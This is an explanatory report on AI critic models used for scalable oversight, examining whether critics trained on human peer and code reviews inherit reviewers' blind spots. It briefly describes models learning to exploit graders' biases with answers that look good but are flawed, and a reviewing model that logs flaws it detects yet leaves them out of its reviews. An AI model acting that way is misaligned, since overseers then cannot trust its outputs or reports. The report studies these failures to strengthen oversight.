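# Critic models and the blind spots of the human reviewers they imitate

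## Critic models and how they learn from human reviews

A critic model is a language model trained or prompted to describe the flaws in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a scientific paper or another model's answer to a question. A written list of these flaws is called a critique, whether a model or a human reviewer produces it. Critic models are already in use. AAAI, a major AI conference, added model-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting, according to *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers. Many critic models learn from human reviews, which can miss flaws.

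Suppose a reviewer receives a paper on a new way to train language models. The conclusion claims that the method beats the standard one everywhere, but in the main table it loses on two of four datasets. The reviewer praises the writing, asks for two more baselines (existing methods to compare against), recommends acceptance and never mentions the table. Later a developer trains a model to imitate this review and thousands of others. One of the training examples is then a paper that contradicts itself, paired with a review that doesn't mention the contradiction, and nothing marks the omission as a mistake.

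In an experiment with a fictitious manuscript, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) describes an empirical paper as a hierarchy in which a method yields results, results support conclusions, and conclusions jointly support a finding. A careful reader needs little more than the paper itself to judge whether the results support the conclusions, whereas judging the method takes outside knowledge.

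### What a critic does, and why oversight needs it

The basic format comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The critic receives a question and an answer and writes a criticism of the answer in ordinary language. In one example, a model was asked about the setting of a story narrated from inside the video game Minecraft. It answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention the video game. A critic for code typically attaches its comments to quoted lines of the program. A critic for papers reads a manuscript and lists its strengths and weaknesses, usually with a score.

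Saunders and colleagues distinguish this task from the simpler one of judging whether an answer contains any flaw. A model can be good at making that judgment but poor at explaining it.

Developers build critic models because they train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, and those judgements get worse as the work gets harder to check. Saunders and colleagues argue that if the people grading a model don't look carefully, the model may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed in ways that exploit the graders' biases. The problem of supervising work that people cannot easily evaluate is called scalable oversight. A critic helps because it is usually easier to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looking for flaws in deliberately misleading summaries found the intended flaw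 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with model-written critiques.

A feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests that a detailed AI critique can cover the evidence broadly while shaping which issues the human supervisors focus on. If a critic regularly misses one kind of flaw, the person relying on it may stop looking for it.

### Where the training signal comes from

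A developer can train a critic model using human critiques for it to copy, human ratings of its own critiques, or scores that don't depend on anyone's opinion of those critiques.

Copying is imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning or behavioural cloning. It starts from a model that already predicts text well. The developer shows the model a piece of work *x* followed by a human critique *c*, and adjusts its weights so that each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of *c* becomes more probable. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(c_t | x, c_1, …, c_{t−1}) over all the tokens of all the critiques. Because probabilities must sum to one, whatever the reviewer did not write at that point becomes less probable, including true criticisms. The marker that ends the text usually counts as a token too, so the model also learns from the review in the example to stop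 after asking for baselines.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of the field, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, that fine-tuning mainly teaches conventions of style and structure, even though some developers have used as many as 79,000 expert reviews. If they are right, a model could lose the habit of reporting contradictions during training but still be able to recognise them. Saunders and colleagues list a related limitation of their own critic, which learned only by imitation and is unlikely to produce critiques that no human labeler would have written.

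In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques instead of imitating example text. Each critique receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring critiques more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The model can therefore learn to make a criticism that no reviewer ever made, but only if it produces that criticism at least occasionally during training and the score rewards it.

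The score can come from human ratings. People grade or rank a sample of critiques, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model's output becomes the score. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI trained its code critic this way. Rating a critique is easier than writing one, because raters only have to recognise a flaw that the critique has already named. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet. There are no human critiques of it to copy, but a critic might still point it out, and a human might then be able to verify it. Raters do have to understand the point, though. McAleese and colleagues warn that raters may struggle to validate obscure claims and to notice important problems that a critique leaves out.

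A checked reward is a score based on evidence such as a known label, a passed test or a corrected answer, rather than on human opinion of the critique. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics both to tell good answers from bad ones and to give helpful feedback. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) bases the reward on how good a model's answers are after it revises them using the critique. Reviewers' habits have less influence on these rewards, but they can still have some because people may have written the labels or chosen the tests.

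Real systems mix these sources, so you can't always tell from the name of the training method how much a model learned from human reviewers. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) first fine-tuned a reviewing model on worked examples from a larger model, with no human critiques as targets, and then applied reinforcement learning. But the reward depended partly on how close the model's overall score came to the human reviewers' average. If those reviewers scored a paper highly because they missed its central flaw, that part of the reward favours a model that also scores it highly.

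### Recall, precision and two kinds of miss

Recall is the share of the real flaws in a piece of work that a critique catches. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true and worth making. Raising one tends to lower the other, since a critic that complains about everything will catch many flaws but waste its reader's time.

Recall is hard to measure on a real paper because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Researchers usually get around this by planting errors, so that they know what the errors are and where to find them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 of the errors, a recall of 71% on planted errors. Its precision is unknown because the papers already had flaws of their own, and nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right. Planted errors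 also may not resemble the ones authors make by accident.

An overall recall figure doesn't show which types of flaw a critic misses. A critic with 70% recall might catch 70% of every type, or nearly all the missing baselines and hardly any of the unsupported conclusions. Testing whether a critic has inherited its reviewers' blind spots requires measuring its recall for each type of flaw and sorting the reviewers' misses by type as well.

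A lapse is a chance miss by one reviewer of a flaw that others in the pool usually catch. A blind spot is a type of flaw that a reviewer, or a whole pool of reviewers, misses much more often than other types of similar importance. If four reviewers each have an even chance of catching a flaw, and their misses are independent, all four miss it about 6% of the time. If each has only a 5% chance, all four miss it about 81% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore makes up for lapses but does little about blind spots. Lapses also do less harm to a critic model's training data, because the model can still learn the missing kind of criticism from other reviews in the collection, while few reviews contain the criticism that a blind spot leaves out.

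The experiment with misleading summaries fits this picture. The critic helped labelers even though it had learned from the same pool of people. It plausibly pointed out flaws that one labeler had missed but another would have caught, although it also had the advantage of up to eight attempts at each summary. The result provides little evidence about flaws that the entire pool tends to miss. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of answer quality rest on human judgement, which is most problematic if labelers make systematic rather than independent errors.

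Published peer reviews show some of both patterns. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments on 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 subcategories. On average, a single reviewer touched on 5.1 of them, and all the reviewers of a paper together touched on 9.2. Other reviewers therefore supply a good part of what one reviewer leaves out. The remaining gaps are harder to interpret, since a paper may have nothing worth remarking on in a given subcategory. Deng and colleagues warn that models trained on such reviews "may risk inheriting this incomplete evaluation logic", but coverage figures alone cannot show that this happens.

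### Three reasons for silence

A critic model may fail to report a flaw because it cannot detect it. Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on papers with planted logical errors, then examined a sample of the errors it missed. The hardest to detect reversed cause and effect, so that "A causes B" became "B causes A". Both versions sound plausible, and telling them apart requires working out what the experiment could have shown. Of 12 such reversals, the model mentioned only three, and those vaguely. Other misses seemed to come from a failure to check. In about half of the sampled cases with an altered result, the model had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure.

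A critic can also detect a flaw and leave it out of its review. ProReviewer shows this because it logs the problems it detects while reading. In 44% of the sampled cases where its review didn't report a planted error in a conclusion, the log had recorded the inconsistency, but the review prioritized other weaknesses. In one of these cases, the log marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the weaknesses listed in the review were missing baselines and limited ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time). That review is nearly the same as the one at the start of this section. Given how ProReviewer was trained, the similarity doesn't show that it learned to write such reviews from human reviewers.

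Most critics keep no such log, so evidence about what they detect is indirect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that always answers "yes" when asked to judge validity, which makes it exactly 50% accurate. The gap between its output scores for "yes" and "no" still ranks the cases well, so the information is lost when the model turns those scores into an answer. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds signals in models' internal states that predict errors but never appear in the written reasoning. Four attempts to use those signals to fix the reasoning failed, so detecting a signal doesn't show that the model could have written down a criticism.

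An easier check is to change the request. *FLAWS* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when told to "review the paper", but did better when told to detect errors. This suggests that GPT-4 left some flaws unmentioned because of how it interpreted a request for a review. It isn't proof, because the narrower instruction could also have helped GPT-4 find flaws it would otherwise have missed.

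The remaining possibility is that nobody could find the flaw in the material given. Seven of Litvak's planted errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were deletions. Litvak removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures, so the edited text contains no false sentence to catch. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would still ask about unreported measures, which seems right. The boundary between flaws that can and cannot be found is therefore unclear, because a reader can notice that the disclosure is missing without being able to tell whether the authors did anything improper. The material available also depends on the critic. ProReviewer reads only text, so it cannot find an error visible only in a figure, however well it reasons.

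Reviewers can pass on to a critic model their habit of leaving out flaws they detected, because that habit is a pattern in the reviews the model learns to imitate. They can also pass on part of their inability to detect flaws. A model that has rarely seen a criticism linking a table to a conclusion has had little practice in making that comparison, and may never learn to make it. The rest of the model's inability to detect flaws comes from its own limits, and would remain even if every reviewer were perfect. Reviewers also cannot pass on a limit that lies in the material itself.

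A critic and its human teachers may miss the same flaws because some flaws are hard for everyone, so shared misses are weak evidence that the critic inherited its blind spots. Testing for inheritance requires comparing a model trained on human critiques with the same model trained on ratings, trained on checked rewards, or given no critique training at all. The result could depend on which alternative is used. Let R_im(k) be the imitation-trained critic's recall on flaw type k, and R_alt(k) the alternative's. If the critic has inherited the reviewers' blind spots, R_alt(k) − R_im(k) should be positive for the flaw types that human reviewers tend to miss, and larger for those than for the types they usually catch. If the difference is about the same for every type, the reviewers' blind spots are not the explanation, and imitation has produced a weaker critic or merely one that writes shorter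 reviews.

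## What human reviewers of papers and code overlook

That comparison requires a list of the flaw types that human reviewers tend to miss. For scientific papers, much of the evidence comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers reported. For code, the studies mostly count what reviewers comment on, and inferring what they miss from those counts is harder than it looks.

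### Planted errors in medical papers

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed an experiment at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers at random to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor methodological errors that the researchers had inserted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They did worse on the minor errors, finding on average between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*.

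Reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide which patients get the treatment, and a biased procedure undermines the results. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers must have caught the other eight major errors in the first paper less often, at an average rate of roughly a quarter. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about the study's context as ones that reviewers are especially likely to miss.

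The gap between reviewers who rejected the papers and those who didn't is hard to interpret. Finding a fatal flaw is a reason to recommend rejection, but a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep listing problems. In another BMJ experiment, Richard Smith, the editor at the time, put eight errors into a paper, and none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five. One of those reviewers said in a letter printed in Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. That reviewer could probably have found more than three. Stopping early makes it harder to measure what reviewers can detect. It matters less for a critic model that imitates the reviews, because the review it learns from lists three flaws whether or not the reviewer could have found more.

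Training reviewers had little effect. Shortly after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the control group, but this advantage had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%). Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that it may slightly improve the ability to detect errors.

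In 1998, Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it and sent it to 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 203 of whom returned a review. The 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 117 who recommended rejection found 39% (abstract reproduced in Sullivan, 2024, *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?*).

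In one experiment, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors overall, so the 68% is not evidence of a particular blind spot for unsupported conclusions. If three reviewers each had a 68% chance of missing the problem, and their misses were independent, at least one of them would catch it 69% of the time.

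Discrepancies may be harder to catch. In one test, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, according to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. The two detection rates aren't directly comparable, because these readers weren't appointed reviewers and one discrepancy out of 39 probably matters less than a biased randomisation. Still, the 5% detection rate suggests that people seldom check one part of a report against another.

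### Missing information in trial reports

Real manuscripts don't come with a list of their flaws, but experts can list the information that is missing. The CONSORT checklist sets out what a report of a randomised trial should contain, so a specialist can go through a paper and mark what is absent.

Moher and Altman (2015), in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, wrote that peer reviewers had identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) measured this share directly in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, using the first submitted versions of 119 trial manuscripts from 24 medical journals. Pairs of experts judged each manuscript on nine points, eight from CONSORT and one about whether the authors had changed their primary outcome (the main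 measure of success) since registering the trial. The journals' own reviewers, 2.5 per manuscript on average, had raised a concern about 19% of the deficiencies the experts found.

Chauvin and colleagues also recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial. Each took a short online course and then checked one manuscript with a tool that breaks the nine points into specific questions.

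| Deficiency | Manuscripts affected (of 119) | Caught by the journals' reviewers | Caught by a beginner with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the authors randomised patients | 38 | 34% | 76% |
| Results for the outcomes | 48 | 33% | 94% |
| Definition of the outcomes | 58 | 28% | 95% |
| Blinding (who knew which treatment a patient got) | 51 | 20% | 57% |
| Participant flow (how many patients entered and left) | 39 | 18% | 92% |
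| Trial registration | 18 | 11% | 89% |
| Switched primary outcome | 36 | 11% | 61% |
| Harms | 71 | 10% | 97% |
| Allocation concealment | 62 | 8% | 82% |

Allocation concealment means that whoever enrols patients cannot know which group the next one will join. Without it, a doctor can steer sicker patients away from a treatment, which largely defeats the purpose of randomisation. More than half of the manuscripts, 62 in all, did not describe it properly, and the journals' reviewers raised the issue for only five of these.

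The reviewers' false alarms are at least as troubling as their misses. They raised concerns in 80 of the 421 cases where the experts found a deficiency (19%) and in 131 of the 650 cases where the experts found none (20%), so a reviewer's complaint about the reporting was no evidence that the reporting was deficient. Some of the 131 complaints may have been fair requests for smaller details, because Chauvin and colleagues told the experts to mark only omissions that would obstruct a systematic review. But when the experts rechecked the 372 false alarms from both groups, they changed their minds on only 8. Reviews like these give a critic model few good examples of criticisms of reporting, and they are a poor guide to when such criticisms apply.

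Switched outcomes are an exception. Reviewers rarely mentioned them, but were right in four of the six cases where they did. Six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. Detecting a switch also requires looking up the trial's registration, so a critic that reads only the manuscript usually couldn't detect one.

The beginners' results suggest that most of these deficiencies are not hard to see. A beginner who had never reviewed a trial, working alone on a task meant to take at most half an hour, caught far more than two or three regular reviewers together. The comparison isn't quite fair to the regular reviewers, who had to assess the whole paper and weren't specifically told to check its reporting. The beginners also raised more false alarms, in 37% of the cases where the reporting was adequate. On harms, they complained about nearly every manuscript, so their 97% is little evidence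 of skill. But they could tell adequate from deficient reporting of allocation concealment, complaining about 28% of the adequate manuscripts and 82% of the deficient ones.

How reviewers are asked seems to matter. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the reporting is. The tool in Chauvin and colleagues' study required reviewers to answer each question, which is harder to ignore than an email.

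*Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports in journals that publish their reviews. After peer review, 54% of the reports still didn't explain allocation concealment, 65% didn't adequately report important harms, and 90% gave no details of the trial protocol, the plan the researchers wrote in advance. Reviewers had mentioned the protocol for only 5% of the papers.

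These percentages overstate what the reviewers missed, because authors sometimes ignored a request or answered it without changing the paper. Hopewell and colleagues counted 16 such cases. The sample also lacks the reviews of papers the journals rejected and most of the academic editors' comments.

Reviewers commented on the conclusions of 32% of the papers, and in 27 cases the authors toned down a conclusion to match the results. This was one of the most common improvements that Hopewell and colleagues recorded, and it fits the finding that unsupported conclusions were no harder to catch than other major errors in the fictitious manuscript. A real reviewer could request more baselines and fail to mention a contradicted conclusion, as in the imaginary review that opened this report, but a large collection of medical reviews would also contain many in which the reviewer criticized such a conclusion.

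Some of the reviewers' advice made the papers worse. In 15 cases, authors added unplanned analyses at a reviewer's request and did not label them as unplanned. Anyone who tries enough such analyses will eventually find an impressive result by luck. In three cases, a reviewer's comments led to a stronger conclusion than the results justified. A critic trained on these reviews could learn to ask for the same changes.

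### What code reviewers comment on

Software developers usually review each other's changes before the changes go into the product. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the defects that reviewers find. Mäntylä observed and recorded nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software. The study also used defect logs from 23 reviews by students on a software quality course. The company's reviewers found 388 defects and the students found 371.

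Mäntylä and Lassenius call a defect functional if it may cause the system to fail when the code runs. An evolvability defect makes the code harder to understand, modify or extend, or makes later errors more likely. About 75% of the findings were evolvability defects. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. Typical examples were uninformative names, missing comments, duplicated code and functions in the wrong place. Only about a tenth of the evolvability defects concerned visual layout, such as indentation. In an experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers took 36% longer to fix errors in the less evolvable of two systems that did the same thing.

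In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made to code under review in two open-source projects. Again, about 75% concerned maintainability and 25% function. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and sorted hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. Reviews also helped team members share knowledge, stay aware of each other's work and find alternative solutions.

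Code reviewers may well overlook functional bugs, but the 75% figure can't establish that they do. Let N(k) be the number of flaws of type k in the code, and R(k) the reviewers' recall on that type. The share of type k among the flaws that reviewers report is N(k)R(k) / Σ N(j)R(j), where the sum runs over all types j. Counting comments gives this share, but not N(k) or R(k).

Suppose reviewers report 75 evolvability defects and 25 functional ones. The same comments are consistent with very different detection rates. If the code contained 300 evolvability defects and 25 functional ones, the reviewers caught 25% of the evolvability defects and all of the functional ones. If it contained 100 and 250, they caught 75% and 10%.

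Functional bugs were probably scarce in the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied. The company's programmers had already run quick tests to make sure their features worked. The students had tested their code too, and each group submitted its highest-graded member's program for review, with grades based on how few failures a course assistant had found. The students' checklist had 22 items on functional defects and only 12 on evolvability, and most said they used it. They still reported mostly evolvability defects, perhaps because few functional defects were left to find.

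Reviewers may report no defects of a given type because the code has none or because they missed them. The reviews found no timing defects, which occur when parts of a program run at once and interfere with each other, and no support defects, such as using the wrong version of an external library. Mäntylä and Lassenius explain that the code under review didn't run several threads at once, so it could not have contained timing defects, and finding none is not evidence of how well reviewers spot them. They think support defects are very unlikely to come to light when someone only reads the code, so reviewers may have a blind spot there, though nobody checked whether there were any to find.

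Comments are also an incomplete record of what reviewers notice. Beller and colleagues found that 10–22% of the changes made during review were not prompted by an explicit comment. Developers probably made some of these changes on their own, but others may have followed a conversation with a reviewer. In either case, the data used to train a critic would contain the flaw but no comment about it.

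Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of product defects, and note that experiments found no consistent difference between review and testing in the number of functional defects detected. These are overall rates. To measure R(k) for each type of defect, a researcher needs code with known bugs, and the simplest way to get it is to plant the bugs, as the BMJ researchers planted errors in papers.

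For now, the best reason to expect low recall on functional bugs is how reviewers work. Bird and Bacchelli found that understanding the code and the change is the key part of reviewing, and that existing tools don't meet most of developers' needs for it. Mäntylä and Lassenius observe that reviewers can often spot badly organised code without knowing the system well. To notice that a tidy function returns the wrong answer, a reviewer has to know the right one, so a blind spot is plausible, though this reasoning doesn't measure it.

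### Misses that reviewers share and misses that vary

A critic model can learn a criticism even if only some reviewers make it, so it matters whether reviewers all miss the same flaws. We can check this with the BMJ experiment because all its reviewers received the same papers.

The reviewers' scores varied too much for chance alone to explain. Houghton gives an average of 2.58 major errors, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9. If every reviewer had been equally good and had caught each of the nine errors independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. So some reviewers were generally more likely to report errors. They may have been more skilled, or more willing to write a long review. Either way, a developer with access to the scores could train a critic only on the thorough reviewers.

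That would help less with flaws that thorough reviewers also miss, which seem to include poor reporting of allocation concealment. In Chauvin and colleagues' data, a manuscript's reviewers together caught 34% of the deficiencies in how authors described randomisation and 8% of those in how they described concealment. If we assume that each manuscript had 2.5 reviewers, all working independently and equally likely to catch a problem, a single reviewer had about a 15% chance of catching a problem with randomisation and a 3% chance of catching one with concealment. Four such reviewers would have roughly an even chance of catching the randomisation problem, but it would take about 20 to have the same chance with concealment. These assumptions overstate how much extra reviewers would help, because some gaps are probably harder to notice than others.

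The failure to report poor descriptions of allocation concealment is the clearest case in these studies of a blind spot shared by a whole pool of reviewers. Beginners with the right questions mostly caught the problem. The reviewers' omission therefore seems to come more from what they think a review is for than from what they are able to see. A model could learn this habit from their reviews even if it could detect the problem.

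The evidence from machine learning and software is much thinner. In 2021, two committees at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, independently judged the same 882 papers. The organisers reported on the NeurIPS blog that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. However, two committees can disagree about a paper after finding exactly the same flaws in it. For open-source code, Beller and colleagues were surprised to find that the number of changes did not depend on who did the review. This could mean that reviewers share the same habits, but the number would also be the same if two reviewers each found five problems with none in common.

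The table below sorts the flaw types by how often reviewers catch them. The "usually caught" column is nearly empty because in most of these studies reviewers missed most flaws of every type.

| Domain | Usually caught | Often missed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and conclusions of medical trials | Biased randomisation, but only by reviewers who recommended rejection | Errors about the study's context; unsupported conclusions, at about the same rate as other major errors; discrepancies, in a test with readers | Errors of clinical content |
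| Reporting of medical trials | None; the best rate was 34%, for how the authors randomised patients | Allocation concealment, harms, registration and switched outcomes, all at 11% or less | Items outside the nine that Chauvin and colleagues checked |
| Code | No rates by type; reviewers most often mention structure, naming and comments | Probably support defects, such as a wrong library version | Recall on functional and evolvability defects; anything about timing defects |

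## Which human misses imitation copies

Let p_k be the probability that a reviewer mentions a flaw of type k in a paper that contains it. If we assume that reviewers worked independently, p_k in the trial reports that Chauvin and colleagues studied was roughly 15% for a poor description of randomisation and 3% for a poor description of allocation concealment. A critic model that learns from such reviews should mention these flaws at the same rates.

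### From the reviewers' silence to the model's

If 100 papers all contain a flaw that reviewers mention with probability p_k = 3%, and each paper has one review, then on average three reviews mention the flaw and 97 don't. Let q be the probability that the model mentions it. The part of the training loss that depends on q averages −p_k log q − (1 − p_k) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p_k. Raising q above 3% would reduce the loss on the three reviews that mention the flaw, but increase it by more on the other 97. Each review that omits the flaw trains the model to omit it too, so a model that imitates the reviewers perfectly mentions the flaw in 3% of its critiques of these papers.

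A developer can have the model write n critiques of the same paper and pool them. The pooled critique misses the flaw only if all n critiques leave it out, which happens with probability (1 − p_k)^n, so its recall is 1 − (1 − p_k)^n. Eight is a realistic n, since Saunders and colleagues gave their critic up to eight attempts at each misleading summary.

Alternatively, the developer can make the model always choose its most likely output. If we treat mentioning each flaw as a separate yes-or-no decision, the model then leaves out every flaw whose p_k is below 50%.

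| Reviewers who mention the flaw (p_k) | Recall of one sample | Recall of eight pooled samples | Recall of the likeliest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | over 99% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 0% |
| 15% | 15% | 73% | 0% |
| 3% | 3% | 22% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pooling samples from the critic recovers nearly every instance of a flaw that 30% of reviewers mention, while choosing the most likely output misses that flaw entirely. For a flaw that 1% of reviewers mention, a developer would need 69 samples to have an even chance of seeing it once. More samples don't help with a flaw that no reviewer ever mentions.

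Pooling also collects false complaints. The journal reviewers in Chauvin and colleagues' study complained about adequate reporting as often as about deficient reporting. If a critic copied both kinds of complaint, pooling would raise its false alarms as fast as its recall.

This idealised calculation assumes unlimited reviews and a model that can fit them exactly. The model must also be able to recognise the flaw, since otherwise it would make the same complaint equally often about papers without it. The formula also assumes that every instance of a flaw is equally noticeable. If instead every reviewer notices the same 30% of instances and misses the rest, the average p_k is still 30%, but eight samples catch 30% of the instances instead of 94%.

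The 50% threshold also doesn't hold exactly for real reviews. A model generates a review one word at a time, and once it has started a list of weaknesses, it has to add an item. The most likely item may be a request for more baselines, even if only a fifth of reviewers make that request. The model can therefore include common complaints that fewer than half of reviewers make, but it leaves out rare ones in favor of them.

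The assumption most worth questioning is that the critic model fits its reviewers exactly. It may not, because a language model has learned a great deal before it is trained on any reviews.

### Why voting works in chess

Some models do outperform the people they imitate. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players up to a certain rating. Their theory begins with much the same result as the one above. In an idealised setting where a randomly chosen expert responds to each input, the model learns the average of the experts' habits. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

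A model can avoid copying its experts' mistakes if we lower a sampling setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each output with the probability it assigns to it, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues show that a very low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Suppose 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly over six bad moves. Each bad move gets 10% of the votes, so the best move wins even though most players missed it.

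This worked for two of the three models. At a temperature of 0.001, a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and another trained only on games by players rated up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. The average gain per move was only about two percentage points in the chance of winning, but in some positions it was more than five. That fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

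The third model was trained on games by players rated up to 1500, and it did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not diverse enough. In positions common enough to compare, the players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. Voting removes errors that differ from one player to the next, so it helps little once the players mostly make the same choices. Zhang and colleagues also say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

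Voting works less well for reviews than for chess moves. Chess players who miss the best move split their votes among many other moves, so the best move can win with 40% of the vote. Reviewers who miss a flaw all leave it out, so a flaw that 40% of reviewers mention loses by 60 to 40.

False complaints are more like blunders. If each reviewer invents a different one, none gets many votes, and a low temperature should remove most of them. An imitation-trained critic at low temperature might therefore have better precision than the average reviewer but worse recall. The chess experiments don't test this, but if this is right, a developer who cares about rare flaws should be wary of low temperatures.

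### Other ways to beat the teachers

Voting, which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call skill denoising, is one of three routes they distinguish in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. In skill selection, different experts know different subjects, and the model learns to answer each question as the relevant expert would. In skill generalisation, no expert knows the answer, but the model works it out by combining what several of them know.

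To compare the three, Abreu and colleagues invented many facts about fictional people and places and gave each simulated expert a mixture of true and false beliefs about them. They fine-tuned small language models on sentences expressing those beliefs, then had the models complete statements of fact. To test denoising, they made each expert right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong in its own way about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts got over 80% right at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

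Abreu and colleagues note that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it, so a vote doesn't correct them. Selection can still work if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy.

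Selection looks promising for critics, since a pool of reviewers may include statisticians who understand allocation concealment. But a simulated expert who wrote nothing about a fact only left the model with one example fewer, whereas a clinician who reviews a trial without mentioning its statistics adds a complete review with no criticism of them. That review then competes with the statistician's review of the same trial as an example to imitate.

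The developer can remove some of this competition with a narrower prompt. The models in the experiment had to complete a given sentence, so they couldn't stay silent. A critic that has to complete a sentence about how the allocation was concealed can't either, and it can draw on the few reviews that discuss the subject. This helps only if reviewers who discuss a subject tend to understand it, and the false alarms in Chauvin and colleagues' study give reason to doubt that they do.

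Generalisation is the only one of the three that could produce a criticism no reviewer has ever made. Abreu and colleagues tested it with questions that required two facts from different experts, such as where a person's employer has its headquarters. The model could recall nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. By analogy, a critic might learn from some reviews to check numbers in tables and from others to question overstated conclusions, and then combine the two. Writing out its reasoning would probably help. But the model in the experiment was given each question, whereas a critic has to identify, unprompted, that a conclusion needs checking.

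### When strong students copy weak supervisors

The calculation of p_k assumes that the model becomes a copy of its teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested how far this happens when the student is more capable than the teacher. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the gap between the teacher's performance and what the larger model would achieve with correct labels, and how much of that gap the student closed. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would close 0% of the gap.

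The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two models. On the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

The students also copied some mistakes. In general, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor is right on 70% of the test cases and the student agrees with it on 80%. The student must then share its mistake on at least 10% of the cases, or a third of the supervisor's mistakes. Some shared mistakes would occur anyway, because certain questions are hard for both models. But when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training,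 as it would if the student were gradually learning the supervisor's errors.

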